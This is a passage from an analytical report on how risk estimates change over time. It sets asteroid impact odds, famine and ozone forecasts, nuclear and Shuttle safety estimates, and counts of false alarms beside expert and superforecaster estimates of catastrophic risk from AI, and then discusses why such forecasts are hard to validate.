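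New observations caused both the rise and the collapse by narrowing the range of positions where the asteroid might be in 2032. Suppose, with invented figures, that these positions form a line 1 million kilometres long, that all of them are equally likely, and that Earth is on the line. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the chance of a hit is 12,700 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1.3 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent, although nothing about the asteroid has changed.

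If further observations halve the line again, Earth has about an even chance of staying on it. The estimate doubles to 6.4 per cent if Earth stays on the line and falls to zero if it doesn't, so the average is still 3.2 per cent, as the averaging rule requires. Of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.2 per cent, about 97 will eventually miss. ESA called the estimate's rise and sudden fall a well-understood pattern.

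By 18 February, the news had reported four figures, each higher than the last. The latest figure was already based on every observation so far, so the upward trend was no further reason to expect a collision, though somebody following the news might have thought it was.

The estimate for the Moon then followed the same pattern. NASA put the chance of a lunar impact at 0.8 per cent in February 2025 and later raised it to 4.3 per cent. Two observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact. NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres from the lunar surface, and attributes the change to better precision rather than any shift in the orbit. Nobody had tried to deflect the asteroid, so prevention did not cause either result.

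Estimates of asteroid impact risk are among the best grounded, yet the estimate for this asteroid rose and then fell, the same pattern the previous section worked out for AI. Predictable changes in an estimate are therefore not evidence that the risk was speculative.

### What sky surveys did to the wider asteroid risk

Astronomers also estimate the danger from undiscovered asteroids. They assume these have sizes and orbits like those in a model population, and calculate how often one would hit Earth. When they find one and trace its path, it almost always turns out to be harmless, so the estimated risk from the rest falls. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) compares this to looking both ways before crossing a street, because the search improves what astronomers know about the hazard without changing the hazard itself.

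By 2010, surveys had found nearly 85 per cent of an estimated 940 near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, which are large enough to cause a global catastrophe. None of those found will hit Earth within a century. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* traces the effect on expected deaths. A 2003 NASA report projected about 150 a year for 2008, and the National Research Council put the figure at 91 in 2010. These are averages over many thousands of years, in most of which almost nobody dies. A year later, astronomers using an infrared telescope cut their estimate of the number of mid-sized objects from 35,000 to 19,500, according to Nextgov's *Maybe we won't all die soon, after all* (2011).

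However, research raised the estimated risk from some smaller asteroids. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened at least 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Scientists had estimated the blast at 10 to 20 megatons, which implied that such events happen about once in 2,000 years. Later simulations suggested that 3 to 5 megatons could have done the same damage. Objects that small are more common, so the interval might be only a few hundred years.

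For objects over 140 metres, the council estimated one impact every 30,000 years or so on average. The rate in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) is equivalent to one every 11,000 years, but it is based on only three impacts among 5 million simulated objects, so chance could explain the difference. Surveys have found only about 47 per cent of objects in roughly this size range. The paper concludes that the rest probably follow orbits like those of the known objects, except possibly any from outside the solar system.

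### The famines that did not come

The biologist Paul Ehrlich forecast in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, regardless of any emergency programmes. A revised edition in 1971 extended the period to the 1980s and forecast at least 10 million deaths, mostly of children, in each year of the 1970s.

Ehrlich started from good measurements. The world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and the populations of many poor countries were doubling faster. He thought food production in those countries was falling further behind each year, and he saw no sign that their birth rates would drop as they had in industrial countries. The weak step was assuming these trends would continue. World population growth was then close to its historical peak, and it has since fallen below 1 per cent a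 year.

Famines used to kill more than 10 million people in a typical decade, and now kill one or two million, according to figures from the research site Our World in Data quoted in Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. A list by the historian Cormac Ó Gráda, cited in Econlib (2014), includes six famines that each killed more than a million people in the 50 years before Ehrlich's book. The worst later famine on the list, in North Korea between 1995 and 2000, killed 600,000 to one million.

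These totals are only a rough test, because they leave out people who die of chronic hunger outside famines. But Ehrlich also wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, and the death rate fell.

Famines have become much smaller, but only slightly less frequent. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* counts about five new famines per decade before 1950 and about four since. The famine researcher Alex de Waal, quoted by Our World in Data, thinks the future of famine depends largely on war, which Ehrlich hardly considered in his calculation.

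People did, to some extent, prevent the famine that Ehrlich foresaw. Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how the country's government oversaw more than 6 million sterilisations in 1976 alone, many of them forced on poor people. India's population still grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, and new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice helped to feed the larger population. Ehrlich had specifically predicted that higher food production would not be enough, which weakens any defence of his forecast that credits those crops with averting the famine.

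The argument resumed when Ehrlich died in March 2026. The New York Times obituary called his forecast "premature", and in reply *The battle to feed humanity is over* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) called it wrong from the start. The reply is right about the famines. People can call any failed forecast premature if it has no end date, but Ehrlich's had one, and by 1980 the worst of it had clearly not happened.

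### Two warnings that held up

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had observed any damage. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry and measurements showing that the gases were building up in the air. CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

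Over the next decade, scientists' estimates of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put eventual ozone loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. The decline after 1979 made the danger appear to be fading. In 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by a third or more. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the extreme cold above Antarctica.

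Scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, eleven years after the first warning about CFCs. Governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, based on the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Prevention changed the outcome in this case. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and scientists expect the hole over Antarctica to close around the 2060s.

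Global warming took much longer to confirm. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C. He worked from measurements of how the atmosphere absorbs heat and had no record of rising carbon dioxide, which was not measured continuously until 1958. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) dates a scientific consensus on warming to about 80 years after Arrhenius's estimate.

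Arrhenius was right that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet, but he probably overestimated by how much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, now puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4°C and is 95 per cent confident that it is below 5°C. Arrhenius also expected the change to take many centuries and to make cold countries more pleasant. Even if he meant his prediction as a warning, it was too early and too mild to prevent anything. Cuts in emissions have since made the worst outcomes less likely but have not stopped the warming.

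Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, uses Arrhenius to argue that "speculative" should not mean "obviously wrong". One example is enough to establish that, but not how often speculation turns out to be right, because people remember Arrhenius for being right and have forgotten most of the scientific speculation of the 1890s.

### Calculations that met real accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team used the method that Weinberg distrusted, tracing possible accidents from the failure of individual components. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, quote a range from the study of one in 250 to one in 25,000 for an accident like the later one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

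That accident happened in March 1979, only four years after the study. Two more accidents have since destroyed the cores of commercial power reactors, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the study's rate implies about one such accident. If that rate had applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 8 per cent.

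This is weaker evidence against the study than it may seem. Rasmussen's team analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had one core meltdown in about 4,500 reactor-years, and the study's rate implies a 20 per cent chance of at least one over that period. The estimate was probably too low, but after half a century of operation it is still unclear by how much. Operators and regulators also made many changes after Three Mile Island, so the later record comes from safer plants than those of 1975.

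A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The estimates included some human error, although Hansen and Tickner state that they left it out. The errors included were mostly omissions, such as leaving a valve in the wrong position, whereas operators at Three Mile Island misread what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling water.

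NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle are a clearer test, because two groups within the agency disagreed by a factor of 1,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

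The dispute was partly about whether earlier rocket flights were the right reference class. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 of them, about one in 24. After allowing for early mistakes that engineers had since corrected, and for special care with parts, Feynman thought a rate a little below one in 100 might be achievable. NASA officials rejected this track record, though they had no other to replace it, arguing that those rockets had carried no people and that a vehicle with a crew would necessarily be far more reliable.

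Challenger broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight. The chance of losing at least one Shuttle within 25 flights was one in 4,000 on the managers' figure and 22 per cent on the engineers'. A second Shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was less than one in a million on the managers' figure and 39 per cent on the engineers'.

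Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA later reconstructed the risk using what it had learned and estimated it at about one in nine for the first few flights and one in 90 by the end of the program. Redesign after the accidents accounts for part of the improvement. The Shuttle's flight record could settle the argument quickly because the true risk was high and the managers' error was very large. If a reactor's true risk is one meltdown in 10 million years, its operating record would not reveal even a thousandfold error in the estimate.

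These two cases are weak evidence that engineers' calculations usually underestimate risk, because writers choose them for their accidents. Few people want to read about machines that failed about as often as their designers expected.

### Counting warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examined a larger set of 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. Hansen and Tickner describe all of these cases as false negatives, meaning that someone gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which precaution turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

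A collection like this can show how long governments delayed and the consequences of the delay. But it includes only hazards that had already proved harmful and leaves out false alarms, so readers can't use it to estimate how often early warnings are right.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and compared each with the scientific literature. Hansen and Tickner presented the results again in the second volume of *Late lessons*, and the totals below come from the list they included there.

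| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Hair dyes and cancer |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
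| It was a false alarm that led to regulation | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms, or fewer than 5 per cent, were confirmed as false. Three of the four were saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease southern corn leaf blight.

The swine flu case shows how a reasonable argument from past events can mislead. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Experts believed every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. They also noted that the epidemics of 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an 11-year cycle, with another epidemic due before the end of the decade, but three epidemics are a very small sample.

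President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Swine flu did not return that winter, and it took about a year to learn that the alarm was false. Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong given what scientists knew, although two small studies had already suggested that the virus was mild.

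The count of four false alarms depends heavily on definitions. To qualify, a case needed government regulation and at least 67 per cent confidence among scientists that the suspected risk did not exist. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but that case does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. The rule is sensible for judging regulators, but not for judging whether frightening claims tend to be true. If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the list would contain 15 false alarms against 28 real risks. But those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, so the right number is between 4 and 15.

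In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued that the total of 28 real risks was also unreliable. He objected that Hansen and colleagues had counted some risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. For example, he said they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. The list gives some support to this complaint, because it classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, while the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

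The sample is also unrepresentative, because most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, several of them by critics of regulation who were looking for examples of excessive fear. The study is good evidence that people who complain about false alarms often choose bad examples, but it doesn't show that fewer than 5 per cent of all warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but that conclusion would require a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out.

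The 28 real risks don't necessarily contradict Garfinkel, who expects about nine in ten serious-sounding dangers to prove reassuring. He was writing about existential risks, and a hazard can be real without being nearly as bad as people feared. Acid rain is on the list of real risks because an official assessment found that it had damaged sensitive forests, mainly high-elevation spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The same assessment found no known harm to most forests.

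### When prevention looks like a false alarm

Ozone depletion was on the list of alleged false alarms because critics had included it in a 1994 book about exaggerated environmental fears, only seven years after the Montreal Protocol. If a treaty prevents a disaster, some people will conclude that the treaty was unnecessary because they never saw the disaster.

The only way to judge such a case is to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In 2009 Paul Newman, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and colleagues modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the model, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Scientists can't observe that world, but they can check the steps in the argument. Chlorine in the atmosphere rose while CFC production was growing and fell after the treaty came into force, and the ozone hole appeared before controls had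 much effect.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a precaution with preventing a disaster that would not have happened anyway. One check is to look at places where nobody took the precaution. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976 to 1977, including in countries with no mass vaccination, so the American vaccination programme cannot have stopped it. This check supports the ozone treaty less directly, because CFCs spread around the whole planet and leave no region unaffected by the treaty for comparison. AI systems that could escape human control might pose the same difficulty, since one failure anywhere could affect everyone.

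Successful prevention also distorts the historical record, because some prevented disasters later look like false alarms. A simple count of past warnings will therefore make them look less reliable than they were. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is probably small for asteroids, which nobody has yet needed to deflect, and large for hazards that governments regulate early.

### How Ord revised his own estimates

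Few people who publish estimates of existential risk later report how their estimates have changed. Ord did so in a talk in February 2024, about five years after he finished writing *The Precipice*. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while the changes for pandemics and AI were too mixed to show a clear direction. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much.

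Ord separated risks that people had reduced from risks that turned out to have been smaller all along, and climate change had examples of both. Emissions were no longer on the worst of the four standard paths and were heading somewhere between the lowest two, partly because of efforts to cut them. Scientists had also learned more about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote his book, the IPCC's likely range for warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance of more than 4.5°C. Much of the existential risk came from that upper tail. The new range of 2.5 to 4°C lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming, but it also excluded much of the low end of the old range.

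The old range for climate sensitivity dated from 1979 and had hardly changed in 40 years of research. Thousands of scientists have studied this single, well-defined quantity with good instruments, so researchers working on vaguer questions should not count on quick answers.

The risk of nuclear war had itself risen, which can happen to a well-studied risk without anyone having misjudged it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to conflict, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was nearing its end. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field.

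Some of the pandemic evidence suggested higher risk and some suggested lower. Covid exposed weaknesses in public health institutions, but several vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected the first to take at least two. Ord also worried that AI language models would help more people make biological weapons.

Ord found some comfort in AI's move from game-playing systems to language models. The danger he had described in *The Precipice* came from agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions, and language models were not inherently agents. They had also absorbed a vast amount of writing about human values. But he thought the growing race between large technology companies added to the risk. The first reassurance had weakened by May 2026, when Cotra wrote that people had stopped debating whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them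 run without a human in the loop, because developers had done all three.

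## What expert forecasts can and cannot tell us

Ord's estimates are one person's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected similar estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts about events up to two years ahead. If people rely more on their priors when there are few past cases, the two groups should have disagreed most about the hazards with the least history.

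### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally looked at another team's reasoning. The organisers offered prizes for good written arguments. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because they could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, as Hadshar explains in an account of the AI results. Participants predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who came closest scored best. The method assumes that careful people tend to move towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to look for the right one.

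A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, taken from Hadshar, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction comes from a reader's comment on the Institute's piece.

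| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |

Like Ord, both groups thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at five times the risk from nuclear war and 38 times the risk from engineered pathogens. But they thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe short of extinction, giving nuclear war 4 per cent and AI about 2 per cent.

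In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI, partly because their figures for AI were large. As a ratio, the gap on extinction from AI was barely wider than on extinction from nuclear war, although nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and governments know roughly how many there are. The disagreement seems to depend at least as much on how extreme the outcome is as on how new the technology is. It was wider for extinction than for catastrophe, both for AI and for all causes together, and there was almost none about natural pandemics, which have killed large numbers of people many times. Six rows are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that people disagree most when they have no past cases to count.

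The groups also differed in more than expertise. According to a passage that readers quoted under the announcement, 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. People who gave a high estimate for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from a general outlook on danger.

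The wording of a question can also affect the answer. When the organisers surveyed members of the public separately, they asked some for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds, with different examples. The median answer was 5 per cent in the first group and one in 15 million in the second. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but the tournament did not test this.

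### Why few people changed their minds

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), three months before the tournament began, that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right and have few good short-term signs to go by. In the tournament, participants discussed their forecasts for four months and were rewarded for persuading others, but neither group persuaded the other much.

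*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially when no result was likely to prove them wrong. As evidence, it reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants had more mundane explanations. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, in which replies often took more than a week.

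A later project brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics. According to Lohn, the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Discussion can't easily resolve this difference, because further arguments will mainly persuade people who already trust arguments of that kind.

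The superforecasters and experts in the tournament disagreed more about whether advanced AI would be dangerous than about whether it would arrive. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. This narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold.

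The two groups agreed far more about what to do. When asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when the organisers asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. They may have thought AI was getting too little attention relative to its danger, even though they considered the danger small.

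### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Three of these concerned AI systems' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and a fourth concerned the date when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened, and come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

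| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by a larger margin. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

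Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but this doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is more reliable. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and this brought them closer to the truth only in AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did, while superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

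Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

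The institute had hoped to use accuracy on early questions to judge whose long-range estimates to believe, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and the estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate quarter. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the groups in the tournament differed so little in accuracy that any correlation would have been hard to detect.

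Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, offers only weak evidence for the sceptics. The experts who scored best put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24 per cent, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another's answers, and many of them had probably been discussing forecasts together for years.

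### What newer panels add

The institute now surveys a larger group regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on how much AI will matter. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's importance in 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the gap. Both groups may still have been too cautious about the near future. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would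 succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already achieved that success rate on tasks that take three hours and six minutes.

In May and June, the panel answered questions about catastrophe for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The paper used the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and asked about two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

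| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even when assuming rapid progress, these experts gave a lower figure for 2100 than the 12 per cent that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament without that assumption. New evidence probably doesn't explain the difference, because AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected. It is more likely that the institute asked different people. This is a serious problem for anyone quoting "what experts think", since the choice of experts can affect the figure more than four years of developments in AI.

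The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts put the chance at 62 per cent, superforecasters at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. Most forecasters had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, both of which have happened many times without AI.

A second large survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced much more alarming numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and, for each one they knew about, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks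 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. The figure was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 21 per cent for deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the other panel's. If a major AI-driven event has a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050, and a one in four chance of coming by 2031 if it does, the chance of one by 2031 is about 16 per cent. That estimate covers all AI-driven events and requires only 50 deaths. The Delphi experts gave a single category of risk a higher probability, although they were supposed to count an event as catastrophic only if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

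Part of the explanation is that the Delphi definition includes gradual and intangible harms, which are not events. Another part is that Saeri and colleagues reported means, while the panel reported medians. If five people answer 1, 1, 2, 5 and 91 per cent, the median is 2 per cent and the mean is 20 per cent. The Delphi experts also rated only risks in their own specialities, and some had volunteered for the study, so they may have been more worried than most. As few as 34 people rated some of the risks.

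The Delphi study is more useful for comparing risks. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no historical rates to anchor an estimate, than about risks such as cybercrime, which have such rates. This directly supports the idea that estimates depend more on priors when evidence is missing. But the experts did not always rank less observed risks higher. False information, which AI systems already produce every day, was among the five most severe. When the experts imagined governments and companies taking practical, affordable precautions, their estimate for misalignment fell to 9 per cent, while environmental harm, which is much easier to observe, stayed at 12 per cent.

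### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways a forecaster might justify such an estimate to a sceptic and argue that all three fail.

People have proposed past cases such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it counts, which is tolerable. Forecasts about wars and treaties are less reliable,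 and forecasts of extinction from AI are far less reliable still.

A tested theory could replace past cases, as it does for asteroids, but we have no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have used the number of calculations a brain performs to estimate when AI will match humans, but these estimates rest on much less well-supported assumptions and do not address loss of control.

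Forecasters are left with personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent, a 48-fold spread. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

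The size of the error matters if governments weigh costs against benefits. A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify drastic restrictions on AI. A 0.01 per cent chance amounts to 800,000. If nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, the calculation can support almost any policy.

### How long it takes to catch an overestimate

A good record on other questions may not be a reason to trust a forecaster about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never reports less than 1 per cent, even for an event with a one in a million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take before F had a 95 per cent chance of a better score than G, if the true probabilities are spread evenly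 between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the judges use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. When the true probability, p, is below 1 per cent, G's score is worse on average by (0.01 − p)². Adding this up over all values of p from 0 to 0.01 gives G's average penalty per question:

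0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

Luck easily hides so small a penalty. Even F's score varies a great deal from question to question, with a variance of about 0.04. If F and G answer different questions, the difference between their scores has a variance of about 0.08. For F to come out ahead 95 per cent of the time, the average penalty has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores. The number of questions needed is therefore:

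1.645² × 0.08 ÷ (3.3 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 2 trillion

Narayanan and Kapoor put it at around a trillion, using rougher figures. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tail risks.

However, most of this luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1 per cent, so the luck on those questions cancels out. The variance of the difference between their scores falls to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹. Narayanan and Kapoor do not work out this case, but a normal approximation calculated for this report gives about 80,000 questions instead of 2 trillion.

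That is still hundreds of times more questions than the tournament included. But only about 800 of the 80,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent, and the rest would not help expose G. A tournament made up entirely of such rare events could therefore expose G with about 800 questions, if its organisers could find that many. The number needed rises quickly as the probabilities shrink. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below one in 10,000 would take about 80,000 questions about events rarer than that.

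Overestimates of tail risks are therefore very hard to detect, but not always impossible. The shortage of reference classes is a harder problem. A forecaster who did well on 800 questions about floods, bank failures and coups would have shown skill with rare events, but we still wouldn't know whether that skill extended to AI.

### What forecasters say in reply

Forecasters answer that someone who calls a risk "negligible" is also giving a probability, just less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on their essay that it is hard to see how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable.

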